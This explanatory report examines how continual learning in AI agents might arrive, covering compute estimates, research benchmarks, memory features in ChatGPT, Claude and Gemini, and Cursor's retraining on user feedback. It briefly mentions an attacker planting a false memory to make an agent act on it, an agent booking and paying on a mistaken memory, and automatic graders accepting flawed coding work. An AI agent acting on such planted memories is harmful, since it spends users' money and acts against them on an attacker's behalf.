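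Greenblatt argued that if an AI could learn as efficiently as the best human learners while using about as much computing as a brain, existing computing power would almost immediately produce vastly superhuman systems. So an AI that learned on the job only about as well as a person would have to learn less from each example or need more computing for each lesson. Greenblatt pointed out that needing more computing for each lesson would slow Patel's rapid route to superintelligence. He also expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn from as few examples as the best humans, by making up for inefficient learning with more data, more computing and practice environments it built for itself.

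Anthropic has since provided a way to check the training figure. On December 4, 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and many had used much less. The count covers reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. By Greenblatt's estimate, 10^26 operations is about 330 lifetimes, a tenth of what he had in mind.

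The largest runs are closer to his figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or roughly 1,700 lifetimes. In the same LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. He guessed that the company's next large run, planned for January 2027, would use about 1.5 × 10^27.

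Greenblatt's argument doesn't depend on the extra factor of ten, since he wrote that an AI with human-level sample efficiency would presumably be very superhuman even at 10^26. The estimate for a human lifetime is much less certain. It implies a brain performing about 3 × 10^14 operations a second for 30 years, and published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several powers of ten. If the true figure were a hundred times higher, 10^26 operations would cover only about three lifetimes, and the argument would lose most of its force.

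By the same estimate of 3 × 10^14 operations a second, processing the fleet's 8 million hours of experience from a single day would take roughly 9 × 10^24 operations. In eleven or twelve days, the developer would use as much computing as it takes to train a typical 2026 Claude model. A large company could manage that. But if learning from the same experience took a hundred times as much computing, each day of learning would take more than all of Grok 4's training, and the developer would have to select a small part of the fleet's experience to learn from.

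The computing needed for each lesson could fall quickly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in model ability to better algorithms, as 机器之心 reports, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one training run. A discovery that let agents learn with less computing could therefore speed up a fleet's learning without any visible purchase of new chips. Kaplan also says computing remains perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a great deal of it.

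### How many agents there could be

A million agents may be a modest assumption. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of the fast memory that limits chip production to estimate how many agents could run on the AI hardware that factories are likely to produce from 2025 through 2027. Agents using the most capable current models and running nonstop could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If each employee works 40 hours a week, that is about 33 million to 167 million agents. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

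The top-tier agents would work 800 million to 4 billion hours a day, 100 to 500 times as many as the imaginary fleet of a million. In the power-law model, that would make them only 1.6 to 1.9 times as skilled as that fleet at *a* = 0.1, and 4 to 6.5 times at *a* = 0.3. So a very large error in the assumed fleet size matters less than a small error in the exponent.

These estimates describe what the hardware could support, and Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centers could hold it back. They also leave open whether there will be enough demand for so many agents. At present, a shortage of computing looks more likely than weak demand to limit the fleet, since Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Supply is growing fast too. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November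 2026) that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the experience available for learning also grew 4.6-fold, skill would rise by about 17 percent at *a* = 0.1 and 58 percent at *a* = 0.3.

User numbers are a poor guide to how much experience agents gather. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, but many of these users may only be asking a chatbot quick questions. To match the 8 million hours a day assumed here, 16 million people would each have to give an agent half an hour of work a day. The work is also split among competing developers, and each can pool only what its own customers let it use.

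### Practice that cannot be hurried

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that getting good at most things requires slow, step-by-step contact with the real world. More computing and more agents can't make a customer pay an invoice sooner, for example. Reed is mainly disputing the forecast that AI systems improving themselves inside a data center would soon become superintelligent at everything. But the argument also applies to Greenblatt's calculation, because having enough computing for 330 lifetimes doesn't give agents 330 lifetimes of things to learn from.

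Reed argues that most work is documented through descriptions and advice, with no record of anyone doing the job. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Better sample efficiency doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. Simulated practice often falls short too, because the system that grades it may judge quality poorly. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the coding submissions that automatic graders had accepted on SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability. In business, much of the missing information is about what other people will want or agree to, and some of that doesn't exist until somebody makes them an offer.

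Reed presents these claims as partly guesswork, and they don't all count against a jump. A large fleet at work in thousands of firms has the contact with reality that Reed says a sealed data center lacks. If Reed is right, deployment matters more to AI progress, companies have a stronger reason to seek their customers' data, and much of the learning would happen where customers could see it.

Slow feedback would still limit such a fleet. A million agents can try a million ways of estimating unbilled costs this month, and the developer can keep the best. But to improve on that method, the agents have to wait for the bills and try again, which they can do only twelve times a year however many of them take part. Feedback comes much faster in programming, where the coding company Cursor already retrains its agent on users' sessions every few hours. Breaking into computer systems also tends to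 give quick, clear feedback, so a fleet might become dangerously good at hacking long before it became good at accounting.

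## Tests of whether continual learning is one ability or several

Whether on-the-job learning arrives suddenly depends partly on whether it is one ability or several. If one method can produce all of it, a single discovery could turn agents that barely learn into agents that learn as well as employees. If different kinds of learning need different methods, agents will probably gain them at different times.

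*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), published in July by a team mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, is probably the most direct test so far. The team tested eight learning methods on sequences of tasks, nearly always with the same small model, and no method did best on every kind of task.

### Eight methods on one model

The model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers gave it tasks in stages and tested what it retained from one stage to the next under each method.

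| Family | Method | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GEPA | Rewrites the model's instructions by trial and criticism and keeps the versions that score best. |
| Prompting | ACE | Keeps a written playbook of advice and edits it entry by entry. |
| Supervised training | SFT | Trains the weights to reproduce correct answers. |
| Supervised training | SDFT | Does the same, but also pulls the model toward its own earlier behavior. |
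| Reinforcement learning | GRPO | Samples several answers to a question and reinforces the ones that beat the group's average. |
| Reinforcement learning | SDPO | Trains the model to prefer its own better answers to its worse ones. |
| Context compression | Cartridges | Condenses a body of text into a small trained add-on and leaves the weights alone. |
| Context compression | In-place TTT | Changes some weights while reading an input, then resets them. |

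After each stage, the researchers tested the model on every task in the sequence, including tasks it had not yet trained on. This produces a table of accuracies in which *R*(*i*, *j*) is the score on task *j* after stage *i*, and row 0 is the original model. Here is such a table for a bookkeeping model, with invented scores in percent:

| | Task 1: invoices | Task 2: payroll | Task 3: tax forms |
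|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0: before training | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Row 1: after invoices | 70 | 36 | 22 |
| Row 2: after payroll | 60 | 75 | 28 |
| Row 3: after tax forms | 55 | 65 | 60 |

Backward transfer measures what later training does to earlier skills. For *K* tasks, it is the average change between a task's score just after its own stage and its score at the end:

BWT = 1/(*K* − 1) × Σ [*R*(*K*, *k*) − *R*(*k*, *k*)], for *k* = 1 to *K* − 1

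In the example, the invoice score fell from 70 to 55 and the payroll score from 75 to 65. Backward transfer is therefore (−15 − 10)/2, or −12.5 points, where a negative figure means forgetting.

Forward transfer measures how far earlier training helps with tasks the model hasn't reached yet:

FWT = 1/(*K* − 1) × Σ [*R*(*k* − 1, *k*) − *R*(0, *k*)], for *k* = 2 to *K*

The model's payroll score had risen from 30 to 36 before it trained on payroll, and its tax form score from 20 to 28 before it trained on tax forms, so forward transfer is (6 + 8)/2, or 7 points. The researchers consider this measure more revealing because a model can only score well on it by learning something that helps with tasks it hasn't trained on yet. Neither measure is enough without the rest of the table, since a method that learned nothing would score zero on both and so appear not to forget.

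### What happened when the world changed in different ways

The first sequence covered three unrelated domains in turn: choosing software tools, answering questions about company finances, and biology. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40 percent, then lost nearly all the gain during the biology stage. ACE showed much the same pattern, slightly less severely. Only SDFT ended with all three scores at or above their starting points. The compression methods were steadier than the prompting methods but learned little.

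Some of the forgetting may be less serious than it looks. Each task required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. A model that worked out the right financial figure but gave it in the biology format would seem to have forgotten finance. GEPA also had to use one set of instructions for all three domains, whereas a business could keep a separate set for each kind of work.

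In the second sequence, the task stayed the same while the facts changed. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and asked the model about facts that had changed and facts that hadn't. GEPA learned the most, getting 24 percent of the changed facts right by the last update, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 32 to 26 percent. Its scoring process rewarded only correct answers about changed facts, so it didn't penalize edits that damaged answers about unchanged ones. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 30 to 15 percent. GRPO was the best of the methods that train the weights, averaging 1.6 points above the original model.

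A cleaner version of this test supports only part of that result. It excluded the many Wikipedia edits that merely reformat a name or reorder a list, and it gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT then no longer harmed the model's answers about unchanged facts, but it still didn't teach the model the changed ones. On the last update, GRPO and SDPO both scored about 0.22 out of 1, compared with 0.17 for the original model. Each set had only 50 questions, so that difference is equivalent to two or three questions.

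The third sequence tested slow drift. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO got worse, probably because share prices are such a noisy reward that it reinforced lucky guesses. ACE was more accurate on past years than on future ones. SDFT's accuracy stayed at about 50 percent on past years but rose to about 62 percent on future years. Cartridges stayed at 55 to 58 percent on both.

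SDFT's 62 percent is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from only 50 test reports. Each year had 50, and by the end of the sequence only one future year remained to predict. Coin tosses would get at least 31 of the 50 right, or 62 percent, about 6 percent of the time.

In the last setting, the agent's own actions changed its surroundings. In Gmail, for example, it might have to create a label, rename it, and then apply the renamed label to an email. An error in the first step could ruin the third. The researchers tested only two methods here, an ACE playbook and supervised training. The playbook raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B, a larger model, on three-step jobs from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. Supervised training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on three-step jobs from zero to 40 percent, but the trained model completed only 6.7 percent of ten-step jobs.

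This setting is the closest to an agent's ordinary work, but it provides little evidence about how agents learn from their own experience. Qwen3-8B learned by copying successful runs from larger models. The ACE agent had no separate set of test jobs, so some of its improvement may have come from repeating jobs it had seen.

### Why no method won everywhere

Each method tends to keep or replace what the model already knows, and the right balance depends on the situation. SDFT keeps a model close to its earlier behavior. This helps when old skills are still useful, or when new evidence is so noisy that no single example should change the model much, but it hinders learning when an old belief has become false. GRPO trains the model to increase its reward, which works well if the reward is accurate. Prompting can add a new rule immediately but does little to preserve existing ones.

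Our bookkeeping agent would face all of these situations in one job. A new tax rate should replace the old one on the day it takes effect, but one odd month of sales shouldn't change how the agent forecasts cash. Learning payroll shouldn't affect the tax rate it uses or its forecasts. The agent would have to recognize each kind of change, or its developer would have to decide in advance.

The researchers conclude that continual learning "is not a single capability." They also warn against treating their results as a final ranking, because the methods might compare differently on larger models or on models that reason at length before answering. In each stage, the methods that train the weights made only one pass through 500 examples, or about 16 updates, so a method that seemed unable to learn something might have needed more training.

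### Methods that might cover more ground

The comparison also used a modified version of SDFT, and the original did considerably better in its own tests. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced the method in January. Distillation means training one model to imitate another, and in self-distillation both are versions of the same model. The "teacher" sees a question and an expert's worked example, while the "student" sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves the probability it gives each word closer to the teacher's. In its basic form, the method minimizes

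*L*(θ) = *D*(π_θ(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*, *c*))

Here *x* is the question, *c* is the worked example, and π is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible answers. The student's weights are θ, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match.

The teacher is useful because a language model can learn a lot from one example in its context window. On a test of choosing software tools, the original model solved 42 percent of the problems, but all of them when given a demonstration for each. Self-distillation is meant to move that temporary improvement into the weights. Because the student trains on its own answers, its behavior changes less than it would if it copied the expert's text word for word, and smaller changes tend to cause less forgetting.

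Shenfeld and colleagues used self-distillation to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on tool use, science questions and medical questions in sequence. The model improved at each and kept its earlier gains, while one given ordinary supervised training lost each skill once it moved on to the next. The researchers also used both methods to teach the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It got 89 percent of the answers fully right with self-distillation and 80 percent with supervised training. On questions that used the new facts only indirectly, such as which countries had needed international aid in 2025, the scores were 98 and 80 percent.

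SDFT's failure to update facts in the July comparison doesn't directly contradict this. The disasters were new to the model, whereas a changed Wikipedia fact replaces something it had already learned. The July comparison also used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, while in the original method the teacher's advantage comes from seeing a demonstration.

The original method needed about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised training and took four times as long, and some forgetting remained. It also worked poorly for turning a model that answered directly into one that wrote out its reasoning. It relies on expert demonstrations, whereas an agent in an office would mostly have its own attempts and an occasional correction. The researchers leave the problem of learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

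A second approach, from *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, May 2026), alternates between GEPA and reinforcement learning, which the July comparison tested separately. GEPA uses the model's attempts, including its errors, to write a varied set of prompts. The model then practices with those prompts while reinforcement learning adjusts its weights, and after a few updates GEPA revises the prompts. The prompts can quickly capture specific lessons, so the weights don't have to change as much.

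In one experiment, Qwen3-8B trained for 200 steps on checking factual claims, 200 on predicting the output of computer code, and 200 on physics. Reinforcement learning alone added 2.6 points on the coding task, whereas the combined method added 21.3. Another experiment tested whether training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to learn fact-checking afterward. When the model had learned mathematics through reinforcement learning alone, its fact-checking score fell to almost zero and stayed there. A model trained on mathematics with the combined method learned fact-checking about as well as one that had skipped mathematics.

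Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of the improvement came from the prompts and how much from the weights. On difficult fact-checking, the model scored 11.6 percent with only the new weights, 10.6 percent with only the new prompts, and 21.2 percent with both. In mathematics, almost all of the gain came from the weights. So a single training procedure can combine more than one kind of learning, and how much each contributes depends on the task. This makes the procedure a plausible route to a general learner, although most of the tests used tasks that a program could grade.

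Google's Titans and Hope designs build learning into the model itself by letting some weights change while it runs. *Nested Learning* (2025), the paper that introduced Hope, trains new models and also examines how to turn an already trained model into a continual learner. If this worked at a large scale, a developer could add the ability to an existing model instead of starting again, which would shorten the time between a discovery and its use in products. But the largest model in the original Titans paper had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion, less than a sixth as many as Qwen3-8B.

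Rich Sutton and his Oak Lab co-founder, Khurram Javed, also favor a general solution. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, they argued that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so every agent must rely on approximations and keep correcting them. On this view, new tax rates and shifting markets are versions of one problem. Sutton's claim that forgetting is curable is based on ideas from the pair's algorithm, continual backprop.

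### How much text memory could do

Agents might not need a new way to update weights to learn on the job. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes that an agent finish each task by writing brief notes that stay in its context window and detailed documentation that it can look up later. In the essay's rough calculation, half of a one-million-token window is kept free for the current task. An agent that did ten tasks a day and wrote 1,000 tokens of notes on each would fill the other half in 50 days. By then, the developer might have released a better model, which could take over the notes and condense them.

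This would supply information without making the model any smarter. The essay predicts that gains in intelligence will come from each new generation of models. It argues that current agents write poor notes because they have to guess what a fresh copy of themselves won't know. Developers could train models to write better notes by rewarding them when their notes help a new instance with later tasks. The essay includes no test of this idea.

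If the essay is right, on-the-job learning would improve with each release, though the improvements could still be large. From its first day at a firm, a new model that was much better at using notes could draw on everything its predecessors had written.

Recent tests suggest that written memory still needs much improvement. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in June. In each of six domains, the problems shared a hidden pattern that an agent could discover as it worked. For instance, one agent answered 40 questions about a database with cryptic column names. Halfway through, the researchers reorganized the database so that some of what the agent had learned became wrong.

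To separate learning from existing ability, the researchers ran each system with and without its earlier experience. Its gain is the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it would have gained 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25 percent. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 simply keeping its whole history in the context window, gained 25.4 percent. The same model gained 18.2 percent with a notepad instead. ACE, running on GPT-5.4, gained 8.6 percent and cost about twice as much as the best system. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback revealed them.

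The results varied widely by type of work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained 65.1 percent in sales forecasting and 43.6 percent on the database, while the best overall system learned almost nothing from playing poker or studying disease outbreaks. People who expect gradual change predict this unevenness.

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found similar unevenness when agents wrote their own "skills," documents that explain how to do a kind of task. Agents succeeded 10.2 percent of the time with no skill document, 27 to 31 percent with documents that AI models wrote for themselves, depending on the method, and 74.5 percent with documents written by people. The self-written documents helped most with work that follows a clear procedure, such as filling in forms. In a category that included tidying files and running simulations, agents did worse with them than with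 no document.

The source of feedback also mattered. In a longer trial on office tasks, an agent that repeatedly revised its own instructions without outside help improved once and then got much worse, while one that could ask a teacher questions improved through all four rounds. A bookkeeping agent whose accountant corrects it may therefore learn much more than one that judges its own work.

Lessons from one type of work can also interfere with another when an agent stores them together. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that files its lessons by type of task and looks up only the relevant ones. In one experiment, this raised its average score from 0.713 to 0.816. Across 27 further trials, it beat an agent with a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never learned by 0.055, so the shared memory was slightly worse than no learning.

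Other researchers are building tests with longer and more varied sequences of tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* has five domains with 100 connected tasks in each. Agents tested on it usually benefited from working through the tasks in order, but the benefit varied widely by model and domain. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues arrange coding, research and reasoning tasks to measure whether agents can combine earlier lessons. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) studies the same question in agents that run machine-learning experiments, where better learning could speed up AI development itself.

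### Whether the pattern will last

These results make it less likely that any existing method will suddenly give agents all the abilities involved in on-the-job learning. They are much weaker evidence about methods not yet invented. In 2015, developers used separate systems to translate text, summarize it and answer questions about it. A comparison at the time would have found no system that was good at all three, but one kind of language model now does them all. That change took several years and happened largely in public, so it also shows that a general method can replace specialized ones gradually.

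Model size is another reason for caution. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that researchers exaggerated forgetting because they studied small networks. Larger size and extensive early training both help models learn new things without disturbing what they already know. Developers already train large language models in several different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. According to the essay, a bigger weakness is cumulative learning, in which existing knowledge speeds up new learning, as when a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster. The essay leaves open whether developers can fix this by combining notes, retrieval and distillation, or will have to remove the division between a model's context and its weights.

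Self-distillation also worked better on larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it did worse than supervised training on a model with 3 billion weights, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. If that trend continued to the largest models, the July comparison would greatly underestimate the method. Text memory shows no clear trend of this kind. In tests by Asawa and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 gained less from experience than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models didn't reliably write better skills.

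The published evidence is thinnest where it matters most, on methods that change the weights of leading commercial models. Outsiders can't freely retrain those models, so researchers have tested such methods mainly on small open models and have mostly used text memory when testing the commercial ones. Only the developers can fill this gap, and they have published little that would. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents another way for language models to retain knowledge as they learn, so at least one large laboratory is working on the problem openly. A company that found a method that worked in all four of the July settings might put it in a product before describing it, and public tests could keep showing only partial methods for months after that.

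## How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were given memory

Text memory is probably the only form of continual learning that most people have used. Since 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have added it to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes running it for hundreds of millions of people. It mostly helps a chatbot remember things about its user, which falls well short of on-the-job learning. But the companies were adding a missing ability to products already in wide use, so it is a useful test of arrival and reach, the first two steps in the argument for a sudden jump.

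### From a list of facts to a background summary

On February 13, 2024, OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT's free and paying users. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a kindergarten teacher who has 25 students and prefers 50-minute lessons. Once ChatGPT saved those facts, she wouldn't have to repeat them whenever she asked for a lesson plan.

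The software developer Simon Willison explained how ChatGPT's memory worked in his blog post *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). Instructions at the start of every conversation told the model that it had a tool called "bio." To save a fact, the model wrote a sentence to the tool, and the software put that sentence into the context window of later conversations. Users could view the saved sentences and delete any of them.

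OpenAI later described two weaknesses of the list. The model usually saved something only after a strong cue, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Saved facts also went out of date, so the trip could stay on the list after the user had come home.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a second system, which it calls dreaming. A background process goes through a user's past chats and writes memories from them, so ChatGPT can use details that nobody asked it to save. OpenAI considers this a "step-function improvement" in personalization, but says the first version wasn't good enough to work without the old list. In June 2026, it released a version that was. If a memory says the user is going to Singapore in July, the new version can change it after the trip to say that they went there in July 2026.

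### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic started by letting some paying users ask Claude to search their earlier conversations, from August 2025. The software finds relevant passages and adds them to the context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* noted that Claude did this only on request, which made it much more limited than ChatGPT's memory.

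A month later, Claude began to form memories without being asked. At first, it condensed a user's chats into a summary that it updated every 24 hours. In July 2026, Anthropic replaced the summary with separate entries that Claude writes and edits during a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude will take the new date into account in the next conversation.

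OpenAI moved from notes written during a conversation to a summary written afterward, while Anthropic did the reverse. After more than two years, the companies still hadn't settled on one design even for this simple kind of learning, as one would expect if developers arrive at on-the-job learning through trial and error.

Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* presented this in 2025 as a way to keep confidential discussions from mixing with other work. But Claude can now use what it saved in a project outside that project too, unless the user changes a setting, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

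In August 2025, Google gave Gemini a setting that lets it draw on past chats (9to5Google, 2025). By March 2026, all US users could also connect Gmail, Photos and YouTube to Gemini for free, according to Google's *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026). Gemini's voice mode gained access to memories in summer 2026 (9to5Google, *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info*, 2026).

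### Who got memory first

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and Anthropic's *Release notes*. Plus and Pro are OpenAI's main paid plans for individuals, and Pro and Max are Anthropic's. Team and Enterprise are plans for organizations, though OpenAI now calls its Team plan Business.

| Feature | First release | Wider release |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: saved facts | February 13, 2024: a small share of free and Plus users | April 29: Plus, except in Europe and Korea. September 5: free, Team and Enterprise users |
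| ChatGPT: memory of past chats | April 10, 2025: Plus and Pro | May 8: Plus and Pro in Europe. June 3: free users, in a lighter version |
| ChatGPT: memory that replaces the list | June 4, 2026: Plus and Pro in the US | Planned for other countries and free users over the following weeks |
| Claude: search of past chats | August 11, 2025: Max, Team and Enterprise | Later: all paid plans |
| Claude: memory | September 11, 2025: Team | September 18: Enterprise. October 23: Max, then Pro over two weeks. March 2, 2026: free users |
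| Gemini: memory of past chats | August 13, 2025: selected countries | Later: Canada and the UK, among others |

Free users usually waited longest, and Europeans often waited too. Google said in August 2025 that Gemini's memory would reach the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland in the coming weeks. But Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* also covers importing memories from other assistants, a feature Google listed as new in March 2026, so British users probably waited more than half a year.

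Anthropic first offered memory to workplaces because the feature raised new safety questions, and said it would keep testing before it expanded access. OpenAI used feedback from its first test to add a notice that appeared whenever ChatGPT updated its memory. The notice was in place by the time free users got the feature.

Cost also limited how widely memory was offered. OpenAI wrote in June 2026 that it had only just become able to offer free users a version of dreaming that was good enough and practical to run at that scale, after cutting the computing needed to serve them to about a fifth of what it had been. Engineering can remove this kind of limit, and a company that delays a release because of cost may go ahead as soon as the cost falls, whether or not anyone has finished studying the risks.

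### What reaches the model

Like the bookkeeping agent's notes file, memory in these products adds text to the context window and doesn't change the model's weights. Memories aren't pooled across users, since one user's memories don't appear in another user's chats.

Memories can still affect the weights indirectly. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns that setting off. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' content by default. But anything a model learns this way takes effect only after another round of training and the release of a new model, and it may have little influence among so much other data.

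Users can also move text memory between products. Gemini can import memories and chat history from rival products, and Claude has an experimental feature for import and export. This matters for Patel's prediction that the leading company will pull further ahead because its model gets the most useful feedback. Customers can take their notes to a competitor, but they couldn't take lessons that the company had merged into its model's weights.

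Some recent features store procedures as well as facts. Since June 2026, some Mac users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have been able to demonstrate a task once, such as downloading a recurring report, and Codex turns the demonstration into a reusable skill. Claude's browser extension gained a similar feature in December 2025. Our bookkeeping agent could learn a month-end routine this way, but it would not get better at the routine by repeating it or learn anything nobody had shown it.

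### What users can see and change

In all three products, users can turn memory off, delete past chats and start a temporary conversation that doesn't affect later ones. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) reported that users can see exactly what Claude remembers and edit it. By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. Users can change this default, but Claude won't save government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status even if they ask.

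ChatGPT's memory has become harder to inspect as it has improved. The original feature kept a list of saved items. The new version shows a high-level summary, which may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. A "Sources" button under each response shows some of the chats, files and emails that influenced it, but not necessarily everything that did. Where the option is available, users can go back to the old list.

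In both ChatGPT and Claude, a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, a user may have to delete the memory, the original chat and any file that mentions it, and disconnect any app that contains it. This is tedious, but an ordinary person can do it.

Most individual users have been given memory automatically, with the option to turn it off. Gemini's memory is on by default, and so is Claude's on personal plans. When ChatGPT gained its memory of past chats in 2025, users outside Europe who already had memory on received the upgrade automatically, while Europeans had to enable it. Anthropic has recently made memory the default in most organizations created since October 31, 2026, though members of older business accounts still have to turn it on. These defaults help memory spread faster because millions of people don't have to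 choose it.

### Dots, Duet and Muse

In autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all offering personal agents, which can work between conversations as well as during them. OpenAI launched its version, called dots, on September 29. A user gives a dot a goal, connects it to apps and decides what it may do without asking. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, where it can keep working while the user is away.

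A dot keeps its memory and its connections to apps between tasks. When OpenAI began letting some users text their dots in October, the text conversations shared the ChatGPT app's memory, so a user could explain a project in the app and ask about it later by text.

OpenAI first offered dots to adults on its more expensive plans, and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK from the Pro launch. On December 2, nine weeks after the launch, it extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan in supported regions and to Pro users in the places it had left out, according to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*. The same update added a view of each dot's activity and let users follow its work on the cloud computer.

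Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet, a proactive agent, to Pro and Max users on October 21. Duet uses Claude's existing memory and adds to it, so it has information about the user from the first message. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks, began sharing memory with ordinary chats in August, but only when it runs in the cloud.

Meta's Muse spread the fastest. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) reported Mark Zuckerberg as saying that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half. People who set up an account may not give the agent much work, but the sign-ups show that a new kind of agent can reach millions of people before anyone has watched it work for even a few months.

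Memory also carries more risk in an agent than in a chatbot. If ChatGPT wrongly remembers that a user is in Singapore, it recommends the wrong restaurants. An agent with the same memory might book a table there and pay a deposit. An attacker who planted a false memory might also get an agent to act on it. Approval rules limit this danger unless users grant the agent broader permissions as they come to trust it.

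### How much memory improves the results

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT could recall facts about a user, follow the user's preferences and account for the passage of time. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* includes the scores.

| Test | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying accurate over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

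The failure rate fell from 32.1 to 17.2 percent on recall, and it also fell by about half on the time test. That is a large improvement for one year, but the new system still went against a user's preferences more than a quarter of the time.

These are the company's own tests, and they measure how well ChatGPT knows its user, not how well it does a job. A system could remember every preference of the distributor's accountant and still estimate unbilled costs poorly. Agent tests, such as those by Asawa and colleagues, are better evidence about work. In theirs, a notepad gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 less than a fifth of the possible improvement. If consumer memory helps about as much, its rapid spread would have made assistants more convenient but not much more capable.

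### How quickly memory spread

The release history mostly supports the view that on-the-job learning will arrive gradually. ChatGPT could save facts in 2024, draw on past chats in 2025 and keep its notes up to date in 2026. Each version had faults that were obvious to the public.

How quickly memory reached free users is harder to judge, because it depends on which version one counts. ChatGPT's saved facts took nearly seven months to get from the first test to free users. Its memory of past chats took less than eight weeks, but free users got a lighter version that provided only short-term continuity. They didn't get the full background system until at least June 2026, about fourteen months after the first release. Claude's memory reached free users in just under six months.

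In the last stage of even the slower releases, the company gave the memory feature to a very large number of people within weeks. Preparation took months or years, but that stage needed little more than a software update. If early users had missed a serious fault, most of the people affected would have been exposed to it at about the same time.

Memory also drew on a small overhang of stored chats. When ChatGPT began to use past chats, long-standing users already had months or years of them. Claude could likewise build a memory from old chats as soon as a user turned the feature on. Companies hold similar records of agents' work, and a better learning method could use those immediately too.

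Text memory also differs from learning in the weights because it can't teach the model a task that the model would fail even when given the right note. If a developer updated the shared weights instead, the developer could still release the update in stages, but customers would have no list of new memories to read or delete.

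## Cursor's coding agent, retrained on its users every few hours

Cursor makes an editor in which programmers work alongside AI agents, and it has its own model for coding agents, called Composer. It has gone further than the chatbot companies by training Composer's shared weights on users' reactions and sending the new weights back to those users the same day. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described the method, which uses reinforcement learning (RL), and reported that Cursor could release an improved Composer as often as every five hours.

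### How a user's reaction becomes a reward

Cursor first used the method on Tab, an autocomplete feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key or ignores it and keeps typing. By September 2025, Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day.

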